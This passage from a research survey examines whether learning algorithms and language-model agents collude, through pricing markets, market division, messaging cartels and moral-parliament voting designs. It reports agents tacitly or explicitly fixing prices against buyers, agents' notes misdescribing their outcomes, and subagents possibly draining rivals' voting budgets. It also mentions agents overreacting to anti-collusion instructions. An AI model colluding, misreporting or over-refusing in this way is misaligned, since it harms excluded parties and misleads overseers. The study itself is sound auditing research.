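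*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) examines the harder case that Green and Porter modelled, in which sellers can't see what their rivals do. Each seller chooses how much to produce and then sees only the market price, which also depends on whether demand was high or low that round. At about a third of the possible prices, a seller can't tell how much its rival produced. The profit gain was 76%, compared with 84% when outputs were visible and demand was steady. Part of that gap comes from the noisy demand. Calzolari and colleagues estimate the effect of hidden output at about 9 percentage points, or 17 with larger swings in demand.

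| Average profit gain | Two sellers | Three sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' prices visible (Calvano and colleagues) | 85% | 64% | 56% |
| Only the market price visible (Calzolari and colleagues) | 76% | 73% | 67% |

Adding sellers reduces collusion less in the second row, probably because the learning problem grows more slowly. A table with a row for every combination of prices grows from 3,375 cells for two sellers to more than 750,000 for four, while a table that tracks only a single market price needs far fewer rows. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to explore, the sellers' profit gain rose from 64% to about 75%.

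The sellers with hidden outputs learned to produce more after a low price, which amounts to a price war. These programs remembered only one round, so they couldn't track how long a price war had lasted, but on average they overproduced a little less each round as the price recovered, until the war ended. A spell of low demand set off the same reaction as cheating. Delegates in a secret lottery would have the same difficulty telling cheating from chance, with much more noise.

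### The case for learned punishment

High prices alone don't prove that sellers are colluding in the economist's sense, since programs that had learned badly might also overcharge. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran an impulse-response test. They took pairs of programs whose strategies had stabilized, forced one to undercut the other for one round, and then let both follow their learned tables.

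The other seller retaliated. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the forced cuts lowered the discounted profits of the seller that made them, typically by 3–4%.

Two further observations supported the view that this was punishment. After a small forced price cut, both sellers priced even lower in the next round. Calvano and colleagues argue that prices would not have fallen further if they were simply returning to their resting level. Across the settings they tried, harsher retaliation was also associated with higher profit gains (correlation 0.76).

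None of the programs learned a grim trigger, the rule of charging low prices forever after any departure from cooperation. The threshold of 2/3 for the three-delegate parliament assumed this kind of punishment. Learners that explore could hardly keep cooperating under a grim trigger, since the first random price cut would end their cooperation.

### An audit of the punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and then switched off learning and exploration. Their collusion index is based on prices instead of profits, and is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the cartel price. It averaged 0.669, so the high prices replicated. The reaction to a forced undercut also replicated, with the rival's price falling in 1,013 pairs and both sellers returning to their earlier pattern in 1,006.

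They then forced one seller to raise its price to the cartel level. This is the opposite of cheating, but in 960 pairs the other seller responded by cutting its own price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, before both returned to normal. Epivent and Lambin had already found the same reaction in this market. It shows that the standard picture of retaliation would look the same if the sellers were reacting to any disturbance. It doesn't by itself rule out a punishment scheme, because a grim trigger also reacts to every departure from the usual price, including an increase.

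The return to high prices is weak evidence too. Two frozen tables map each of the 225 possible price pairs to a fixed next pair, so the sequence of prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of tables, every starting point led to the same repeating pattern, so these pairs return to their old prices after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found the same in 92% of their runs and took it as a sign that cooperation was robust. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested tables filled with random numbers, which returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time. Trained pairs did so 99% of the time and took about 5 rounds instead of 14. Training clearly had an effect, but returning quickly from any starting point is different from responding specifically to cheating.

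A punishment also has to make cheating unprofitable. Undercutting for one round and then going back to the learned table lost money in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan for a seller that knew its rival's frozen table, allowing for all of the rival's reactions, and found that it would raise discounted profits by 17.5% on average. Both sellers were already doing as well as they could in only one pair. If threats kept the prices high, no plan should have gained much.

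This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that in about half of their runs each seller's pricing was a best response to the other's along the path they followed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check considered only a single price change, after which the seller went back to its own table. Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, which fits that reading, since a search over all plans would not be linear. A seller's table is unreliable in states it seldom visits, so a price cut followed by bad play from the table can lose money where a well-planned series of cuts would make some. Different training also explains part of the gap. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%, which is still a lot but comes from only ten sellers.

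In the most telling test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen sellers from separate runs, and the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. A seller that had learned a general rule, such as charging a high price and punishing anyone who cuts, should have colluded better with a new partner that had learned the same rule. Each seller had instead learned reactions that lead back to high prices only in combination with those of its original partner.

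The trained sellers also did badly against a partner that would have enforced a bargain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with a hand-written grim trigger strategy that started at a high price. Within four rounds, 77% of the trained sellers undercut it, and they never recovered its cooperation. Hand-built punishment rules fit into the same 225-row table, so the table's size does not explain the failure.

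These results suggest that the high price is a convention between two particular sellers. Either seller could often earn more by leaving it, but neither has learned how, and each one's reactions keep bringing the other back to the few states it knows well. In an enforced bargain, by contrast, each seller keeps to the high price because it would lose more money by leaving than it would gain.

### How sellers can fail to learn that cutting pays

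This may happen because the update equation revises only the cell for the action the program took. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which short-sighted programs also updated the value of prices they had not charged, using the profits those prices would have earned. These programs came down to competitive prices. In a related explanation for programs with no memory, Banchio and Mantegazza proposed that the two sellers' errors become correlated because both learn from the same joint history, and that this correlation can keep both at high prices without any threat.

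Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that sellers can lock themselves in like this. Suppose two sellers start with tables that contain only zeros, and both pick the high price in every round of exploration. The estimate for repeating the high price rises, while the estimates for undercutting stay at zero because neither seller ever tries it. When exploration ends, both go on charging the high price forever. With two sellers and 15 prices, the proof's lower bound on the probability of this outcome is at most 1 in 50,625. The proof counts only one of many paths to lock-in, so it shows that lock-in is possible but doesn't estimate how often it occurs. The same argument works for the competitive price, and the price the sellers settle on depends on what they happened to try.

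In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, though, the sellers did try undercutting. Through random exploration alone, they visited each cell about twenty times on average. Most of those visits must have happened while the rival was also choosing many of its prices at random, so the sellers would have learned little about how it would react once it had settled. Chica and colleagues point out that after long exploration, a seller's low estimate of the value of undercutting may reflect a punishment it really has learned to expect.

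They also prove that a learned table amounts to a grim trigger when it ranks the high price first after a round in which everyone charged it, and the competitive price first after any other round. Sellers who are patient enough then have no reason to deviate, and the patience threshold is the same (d − r)/(d − p) as for the exchange of votes. The result does not show how often learning produces such a table.

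The clearest evidence that Q-learners can learn real punishments comes from critics of the original study. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reduced the market to two prices, which leaves each seller only 16 possible rules, few enough for a computer to check them all. In 41% of runs, both sellers learned a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift, under which a seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the last round and the low price otherwise. A seller that undercuts gains 0.030 at once, then loses 0.115 in one round of low prices before cooperation resumes. The punishment works because the loss exceeds the gain, and each seller's rule is a best response to the other's.

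However, about 53% of the runs ended in pairs of rules that were not best responses to each other. The share of runs that ended in either win-stay, lose-shift or a grim trigger ranged from 55% when exploration faded slowest to 1% when it faded fastest. Den Boer and colleagues also showed that sellers with no collusive rule can produce the price pattern that Calvano and colleagues interpreted as punishment.

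In a later paper, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso discuss, Calvano's group still classed the collusion as genuine, citing the impulse responses and the fact that collusion weakens as the discount factor falls. The second point is some evidence, since high prices caused purely by ignorance would not obviously vary with the discount factor. But changing the discount factor also changes how fast a Q-learner updates its estimates, as the 2020 paper notes, so the effect could come partly from worse learning.

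On balance, the evidence suggests that learners in the 15-price market follow a convention that happens to deter simple price cuts. In smaller problems with long training, real punishment emerges. Nobody can yet say which is the better guide to more capable learners, because the audit covered only table-based programs, and its argument that prices must eventually repeat doesn't apply to neural networks.

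It is also unclear how far a wider choice of actions protects against collusion. With a fixed amount of training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the index fall from 0.64 to 0.24 as the number of available prices grew from 15 to 100. Calvano and colleagues, who kept training until the sellers' strategies stabilized, still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices.

### Petrol stations in Germany

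The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the study used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict adoption by individual stations.

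Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition between stations. If it had only estimated demand better, we would expect margins to rise at stations without rivals too.

The study of German petrol stations doesn't show that the programs learned to collude because, as Chica and colleagues point out, its data don't reveal what the algorithms learned. Harrington (2024) notes that many of the stations used software from one outside firm, a2i Systems. The higher margins could therefore come from either the software's common design or separate programs adapting to each other. Apparent collusion among delegates built on the same language model could likewise have either cause.

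### Delegates trained together

Voting for a partner's bill corresponds to charging a high price, and voting sincerely corresponds to charging a competitive price. The comparison is loose because the pricing experiments had no excluded seller and the buyers were not learning. Three colluding sellers could all profit at the buyers' expense, but in the three-delegate parliament a pair can profit only at the third delegate's expense. These experiments therefore don't show whether learners would collude as a pair, collude as a group of three, or not collude.

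Cooperation was also easier to sustain in the pricing games than it would be in the three-delegate parliament. In the two-price market, one round of low prices was enough to deter a price cut, because the firm that made the cut lost almost four times what it had gained. In the parliament, a delegate gains 2 by defecting and loses only 1 from a single session of sincere voting. Win-stay, lose-shift would therefore fail at any discount factor, and the delegates would have to learn longer punishments. If the other delegates each lost 1 from a passed bill instead of 2, a delegate would gain 1 by defecting and lose 2 from a session of punishment, so a discount factor of 1/2 would be enough to sustain cooperation.

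If two delegates learn to exchange votes, the third loses just as much whether they are enforcing a bargain or following a convention. But a principal who wants to stop the exchange would need to know which they are doing.

Delegates keep an enforced bargain because breaking it would bring later losses. Rewarding them only for the current motion would therefore undermine the bargain, and hiding individual votes under a lottery could too. More training would not break it, because a delegate that understood its partner better would see more clearly that defecting was a mistake. Giving the delegate a new partner might not disrupt the bargain for long either, if both had learned the same general rule.

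A convention should be vulnerable to better learning. If training also showed each delegate what it would have gained from the votes it didn't cast, once its partner's later reactions were counted, the delegate could discover that it would do better by defecting. New partners should disrupt a convention too, at least among frozen delegates whose habits fit only each other. But habits may not always be so specific. When Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn re-matched frozen sellers in an earlier test, prices also fell to the competitive level on average, but they found that collusion carried over to new partners when each seller could see only its own last price.

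Delegates that keep learning could also form a new convention. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their sellers and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit than the original pairs. With hidden outputs, the gain fell only from 75% to about 40%, and Calzolari and colleagues saw it pass 60% again within a few thousand rounds.

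## What language-model agents do in simulated markets

Q-learners start with no information about prices, and two of them need hundreds of thousands of rounds together before their prices settle. A language model has already been trained on text about cartels, price wars, reciprocity and bargaining. A researcher can make it a seller with about a page of instructions (the prompt), and it often settles on a price within a few hundred rounds.

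A language-model agent also adapts differently. In the experiments below, it adapts through the text it receives each round, which includes recent prices and its own notes from the round before, while the model itself stays fixed. Someone can also rewrite the prompt between runs. None of this requires joint training, so a designer who builds a parliament from prompted models can't rule out collusion just because the models were trained separately.

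### High prices from a page of instructions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the cartel price is just over 1.92. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, an agent received its cost, the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had last written down. It then wrote its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. The agents had no information about the demand formula or that their rival was a machine, and they couldn't exchange messages.

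Fish and colleagues tested two prompts, both of which told the agent to seek the highest long-run profit and encouraged it to explore. In the first, they added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the second, they permitted risky or aggressive experiments and noted that a seller usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. They ran each prompt 21 times in late 2023 and early 2024, and both led to prices above the competitive level. With the first prompt, profits came close to those of a perfect cartel, and prices sometimes exceeded the cartel price. With the second, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds.

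The remark about selling more gave the agents no new information, since agents with the first prompt consistently answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked them whether a lower price usually sells more. The difference probably came from what each prompt emphasised. Wording mattered even more in auctions where two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. Agents reminded that lower bids bring higher profits kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often kept less than 1%.

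A third pricing prompt included the statement that profit now is always preferable to profit later, which should have made collusion harder. But the average price barely changed (1.685 compared with 1.689), and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to downplay it, made the model attend to it more. A general instruction to favor the present may therefore not make delegates short-sighted.

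In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with the newer GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, and the profit gain was about 43%, roughly half that of the Q-learners.

### What the agents wrote

The GPT-4 agents' plans offer some evidence about why prices stayed high. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The prompt that led to higher prices also led to more of these sentences.

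A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes had any effect. They reset runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence, and let the agent set its next price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039 when the sentence was about avoiding price wars and fell by 0.038 when it was about undercutting. Erasing the old notes can't explain both results, so the agents were acting on what the notes meant. The effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and cartel prices.

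The evidence that agents punished price cuts is weaker. With the first prompt, a price cut of 0.10 by one agent was associated with a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next round, and with the second prompt the response was only a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a scheme of rewards and punishments. But such a small average response would hardly deter price cuts, and their statistical model treats price rises and cuts alike, so it can't distinguish retaliation from following the other seller's price. The same ambiguity arose in Q-learners' reactions to forced price rises. An impulse-response test on the language-model agents would be more informative.

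Asking a model about its intentions is even less informative. GPT-4 answered no when asked whether it would lead a merchant into a cartel. A designer who asked prospective delegates about secret alliances could get an equally confident and useless answer.

### Rewriting the prompt for profit

People increasingly use one language model to improve another's prompt, which lets agents learn from many runs. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested this on two GPT-5.2 sellers. The sellers started with only a general instruction to maximise profit and explore widely, and played 30 periods in each of four markets. Another language model, the optimiser, then read each seller's records from each market in turn and revised a page of advice for both sellers. Tian repeated this cycle three times. Tian required the optimiser to keep its advice general,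 without specific prices, and forbade it to use the page to pass secrets.

The sellers charged more than the competitive price from the start, so optimisation did not create the high prices. It made prices steadier and profits more evenly balanced, and moved each seller's profit closer to its cartel level, without significantly changing their total profit. The difference in closeness to the cartel level between the original prompt and the third revision was statistically significant (p = 0.03), though with only four training markets this is modest evidence. The sellers behaved similarly in four new markets with different demand, so the advice was not just a record of prices that had worked before.

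The first revision advised sellers to consider their price relative to their competitor's and to reverse a small price increase if it caused a sudden loss of sales. The second advised them to "ratchet" upward when competitors' prices drifted up, keeping a stable gap, and to wait for a second bad result before changing course. The third recommended pricing clearly below the most expensive seller and advised against matching another seller's price or experimenting late in the game.

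Tian regards these rules as a means of tacit coordination, since a stable gap between two prices lets them rise together. That is plausible for the upward ratchet, but much of the rest is advice any seller might follow, and the recommended discount is a form of undercutting. The abridged versions that were published never mention cartels, cooperation or retaliation, and an auditor would find no instruction to collude in them.

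The design favoured coordination because both sellers received the same advice, and that advice was optimised for their combined profit, which is also what a cartel maximises. The study therefore shows what can happen when one party tunes both competitors, and is weaker evidence about firms that tune their agents separately. Joint tuning may be the more relevant case for a moral parliament, since a designer could easily optimise one shared prompt for all the delegates. If the score used to optimise it ignored some theories' losses, the prompt could come to favour the other theories without naming them.

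### Different patience, more sellers and mixed models

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. The prompts stated a numerical discount factor of 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. Most experiments used a small, 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and a shorter series used GPT-5-mini. The table gives average prices in the same two-seller market.

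| Sellers | DeepSeek, 32 billion parameters | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 |

An explicit discount factor of zero therefore lowered prices, which the vaguer wording in Fish and colleagues' experiment had not done. Differences in patience or information between sellers also lowered prices with both models. But "fragility" describes the DeepSeek results better than those for GPT-5-mini, whose mismatched pairs still charged more than the cartel price of about 1.92. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, prices fell to 1.04, barely above cost and far below the competitive level. If delegates overreacted in the same way to a ban on coalitions, they might also refuse legitimate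 compromises.

Pairing a DeepSeek agent with a Q-learner kept prices from settling. They averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner was frozen and 1.58 when it continued learning. Pairing the DeepSeek agent with a smaller version of itself had little effect on the price, which was 1.78.

Agreement took longer with more sellers. Three patient DeepSeek agents reached an average price of 2.00, four reached 1.63, and five never met the criterion for settling within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues describe these prices as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but they use the competitive price for two sellers throughout, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The same demand formula gives about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, which puts the agents' prices 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level. The three sellers had reached the cartel price for a market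 of three, which is exactly 2.00. Collusion weakened with four and five sellers, but less than the published percentages suggest.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from different companies in a four-seller market, using the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek with as little reasoning as each allowed. When all four sellers used the same model, the average profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and −15% for GPT. GPT's figure was negative because in most runs its sellers' prices drifted so far above the cartel level that buyers left, not because the sellers competed fiercely.

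Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92%, more than either model achieved alone, while one seller of each kind averaged 2%. These individual figures are tentative because Lee ran each combination 20 times and none of the seven mixing effects is significant on the main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

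The high prices seem to reflect inertia, with little sign of the threats that sustain an enforced bargain. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models mostly stopped adjusting. From then on, when a rival undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. When two Gemini sellers shared a market with two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers kept the price up, but the DeepSeek sellers priced six cents lower and earned more, by about a quarter of the gain from collusion.

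The agents' notes could be misleading here too. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, but the notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

The success of Gemini and Claude together suggests that swapping partners would do little against habits each model already has. In the re-matching test, Q-learners mostly lost their high prices with new partners. Gemini and Claude coordinated within a few dozen rounds, though they had no joint training. The comparison isn't exact, because the Q-learners were frozen, while Lee's agents could still adapt to each other.

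### Dividing the market instead of raising the price

Sellers in these pricing games cooperate by all doing the same thing, whereas delegates who trade votes give way on different issues. The closest market equivalent to vote trading is an experiment in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), in which two firms could each produce two goods. In the main version, firm 1 could make good A for 40 a unit and good B for 50, while firm 2 had the opposite costs. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity produced.

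If the firms competed for only one round, each would make about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, for a profit of about 1,444. If each made only its cheaper good, at 60 units, it would earn 1,800. Either firm could then earn an extra 200 for one round by also making 20 units of the other's good. If that led to permanent competition, the condition from the vote-trading example would give a threshold of 200/(2,000 − 1,444), or 0.36. Dividing this market is therefore easier to sustain than the three-delegate vote exchange, which had a threshold of 2/3. If both goods cost both firms 50 per unit, the threshold rises to 0.69, because each firm gives up more by leaving a good to the other.

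Lin and colleagues paired each of six models with a copy of itself to run competing firms for 50 rounds. Neither firm knew how long the game would last or what the other earned, and they couldn't communicate. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only producer of one good, and buyers' gains from trade fell to 73% of the competitive level. Firms also divided the market when their costs differed only slightly, at 49 and 50. Many models divided markets, but only a few also held back enough output to harm buyers.

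Lin and colleagues observed that firms never returned to a good they had abandoned, and inferred that the firms expected retaliation. One GPT-4.1 agent wrote that it should watch for retaliation. However, the prompt included a suggestion that making little or none of a good might be worthwhile, especially at high cost, and another note included advice to leave a good because it was unprofitable. A firm that followed this advice would behave the same way whether or not it feared retaliation. One Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent considered returning to a good it had left because its competitor had cut production. The experiment is good evidence that language models can divide issues between them without communicating, but only weak evidence that threats maintain the division. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the same kind of market to compare instructions with enforced rules.

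### Price-fixing by message

Agents that can talk to one another may collude explicitly. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post, describes auctions in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds and could send one another private messages. The agents were told to maximise their own profit and that another system handled risk checks, but were given no hint about what the messages were for. The sellers used them to agree on minimum prices and to take turns making the best trades.

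Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality out of 10. Across 13 models from 2025, the share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since they depend on o3's judgement and o3 was one of the 13. The messages are stronger evidence, because sellers openly proposed prices and asked one another to agree. Blocking messages between sellers did not end the practice, as some sellers then arranged prices with individual buyers.

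*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studies a similar market, in which each seller can send the other sellers one message per round. It also finds that groups of different models are not always less likely to collude than groups of a single model.

Neither study shows that the sellers would have reached the same arrangement silently. In a moral parliament, the same offer to take turns would be legitimate if made on the record.

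### How far a parliament resembles these markets

A standing parliament shares three features with these markets. The first is repetition. Sellers met for hundreds of rounds without knowing when the game would end, and delegates may also sit together indefinitely. But repetition only matters for a prompted model if the model receives a history or notes. A delegate that starts every motion with a blank context has no record of who supported it last time, although it could still have habits from its training.

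Sellers in most of these experiments could also see each other's prices, much as delegates can see published votes. Hiding prices from one of the two DeepSeek sellers lowered the average price from 1.80 to 1.58, so visibility helped them keep prices high but was not essential.

Collusion harms the buyers in a market and the third delegate in a parliament. But the pricing experiments modeled buyers with a demand formula, so their only possible response was to buy less, whereas an excluded delegate can try to win over one of the colluding delegates.

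A moral parliament has no single scale like profit, but that alone need not prevent delegates from exchanging support, since the firms in Lin and colleagues' study divided markets without knowing each other's earnings. Those firms could, however, check their own profits every round. A moral delegate receives no such figure unless the designer supplies one, so it would have to judge for itself how much its theory loses when it supports a partner's motion and how much it gains in return, and it could easily misjudge either. Evaluators that scored every outcome for every theory would help the principal audit the parliament, but delegates that saw the scores would also find it easier to learn which exchanges benefit their theories.

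A parliament also has no obvious joint target. Any seller can try a higher price, and two sellers who both do so are already coordinating. Delegates have no equivalent move. A delegate has to find a partner, a motion on which to give way and another on which to expect support, and the partner has to settle on the same trade. This should make tacit exchange harder to start than high prices. The two-good experiment suggests it might still happen when two theories clearly have their main stakes in different motions. Those stakes could guide delegates just as the firms' costs indicated which good each should leave to the other.

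## Moral delegates that have been trained or designed for training

Unlike sellers in a simulated market, who all pursue profit, each moral delegate has to pursue whatever its theory values. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained such delegates to vote in small simulated dilemmas. In 2023, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed a parliament of language models that would learn to edit one another's proposals, though they tested only the part that scores the results. Neither team looked for coalitions, but their reward rules indicate where one could form.

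### Voting on a budget

Ecoffet and Lehman consider a single agent, such as a robot, whose designer is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory scores every action and its immediate result on its own scale. In Nash voting, each theory has a subagent, a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning to maximize that theory's total score over an episode.

Every subagent starts the episode with the same budget. At each time step, it casts a vote of any size for or against each available action. The program multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, adds them up and carries out the action with the highest total. It then reduces each subagent's budget according to its votes. In the main experiments the reduction is the absolute size of the vote, so a vote of 0.3 against an action uses as much of the budget as a vote of 0.3 for it. If a subagent's votes would exceed its remaining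 budget, the program scales them down to fit, and the subagent can't vote again until the next episode.

The designer could have scaled the budgets by credence instead of the votes, but this can reward blocs. Suppose casting v votes uses v² of the budget, deontology (which judges actions by rules) has a credence of 40%, and utilitarianism has 60%. With budgets of 0.4 and 0.6, their subagents can cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer now splits deontology into two versions with the same preferences and 20% each, they can cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes together and win. Any two delegates that voted alike would get the same bonus, which scaling the votes instead removes.

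Ecoffet and Lehman also object to lotteries, which have the same weakness here as they do with lock-out motions. If the agent held a lottery at every step, a theory that favoured shutting down the internet forever would eventually be chosen, even with a credence of only 0.1%.

### Compromise in trolley problems

The experiments use grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. In the classic version, the agent can divert it onto a track with one person. Under utilitarianism, everyone harmed counts, so diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −X. Under deontology, only the harm that the agent causes counts, so diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0.

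When many lives are at stake, even a modest credence in utilitarianism ought to be enough to divert the trolley. Under Nash voting, however, the theory with more credence got its way regardless of the number of lives at stake. With only one dilemma per episode, neither subagent had any reason to save its votes. Ecoffet and Lehman then put two dilemmas into each episode, without refilling the budgets or revealing the second dilemma's stakes in advance. The subagents now spent fewer votes on the first dilemma when its stakes were low. A budget that covers several decisions can therefore give delegates a reason to concede minor decisions for the sake of major ones, which is also what Newberry and Ord wanted from vote trading.

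Another version adds a compromise option, so the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Let it hit X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| "Altered deontology" | −1 | −4 | 0 |

Neither main theory ranks diverting first, but if X is above 2, diverting avoids the outcome that each ranks last. Apart from minor artifacts, Nash voting never chose it. A single vote with credences of 55% and 45% shows why. The larger theory's subagent can put its whole budget behind its favourite option and win even if the other subagent uses its whole budget to oppose it, just as a party with 51 seats can win under plurality rule.

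Compromise partly returned when the subagents trained against unknown opponents. Each subagent's role in training was chosen at random from utilitarianism, deontology and the artificial altered deontology. In testing, utilitarianism always faced deontology, and the agent now sometimes diverted the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that the stronger subagent had not compromised before partly because it had learned enough about its opponent to counter its votes. The result is only suggestive, because they trained each variant once and this variant's outcome kept shifting during training.

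### What a third theory would change

Each of these episodes had only two subagents, so two delegates could not form a coalition against a third. The unknown-opponent variant had three sets of preferences but still only two voters, and the three-theory cases in the appendices are thought experiments.

The experiments left little room for reciprocity either. A network's inputs were the grid, X, the credences and its remaining budget, with no record of how the other subagent had voted. In episodes with two dilemmas, the networks could also see how many remained, so they knew which was the last. The most interesting test would be to repeat the dilemma with a compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman tried this, but the outcome never settled, and they are not sure that a stable equilibrium exists.

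With three theories, budgets could produce something that looks like vote trading even if no delegate returns a favour. Suppose each member of the three-delegate parliament has equal credence and a budget of 1, and tied bills fail. If they vote in proportion to their stakes, each puts 3/7 behind its own bill and 2/7 against each of the others, so every bill fails by 4/7 to 3/7. But any of them could then pass its own bill by putting its whole budget behind it. If all three do this, every bill passes and each delegate gets −1. None can gain by changing its vote alone, because blocking another bill would take its entire budget and its own bill would then fail. An auditor might mistake this lack of opposition for a secret exchange of votes.

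Ecoffet and Lehman also worry that a subagent might steer the agent into situations with high stakes for a rival, so that the rival uses up its voting budget. They did not test this. For example, the deontological subagent might bring the agent close to a switch that would harm hundreds of people. Even if the deontological subagent did not favour pressing the switch, the utilitarian subagent would have to spend votes to make sure that the agent left it alone, and would have fewer for later decisions. This resembles the blackmail that Bostrom wanted to rule out.

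One experiment included a "doomsday" option of this sort, and adding it did not change what the agent chose under Nash voting. The subagents had apparently not learned the tactic. But this is weak evidence, because each episode had only one dilemma, so a subagent had little to gain from a rival's empty budget.

With three theories, emptying one theory's budget would help both of the others, whether or not they had coordinated. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that methods for encouraging cooperation among reinforcement learners might help. That seems safe with two subagents, but with three, the same methods could teach two to cooperate against the third. The networks also take the credences as an input, so a designer can revise the credences without retraining. In a larger parliament, a network could use that input to learn which partners would give it a majority.

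### Votes computed from learned values

Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative, variance voting, does not let subagents choose their votes. For each theory i, a network estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the total that the theory can expect if the agent takes action a in state s and afterwards follows the policy that all the theories jointly produce. The program turns this into a vote:

vote of theory i for action a = Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ.

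Cᵢ is the theory's credence, and μᵢ(s) is its average value over the actions available in state s. To get σᵢ, the program takes the variance of the theory's values across actions, averages it over the states the agent visits, and takes the square root. Dividing by σᵢ stops a theory from gaining influence just because its values are on a larger scale.

The estimates have to reflect the joint policy. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the action the theory prefers, which is often false when other theories also vote. In one version of the dilemma, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Under Q-learning, the utilitarian side voted for the lie because its estimates assumed the push would follow. It then often lost the next vote, so the lie achieved nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by updating each estimate with the action the agent actually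 takes next.

Since no network chooses its votes, none can learn to bluff or trade them. Variance voting also responds to stakes. If we treat the classic dilemma as a single decision and spread X evenly from 1 to 10, as in training, the formula requires a credence in utilitarianism of about 84% to save two people but only 37% to save ten. In the experiments, variance voting chose the compromise when credences were fairly close. It can also achieve the gains from vote trading without any trades. In the three-delegate parliament, it would reject the bills if each were worth −2 to the other delegates, and pass them if each were worth −1.

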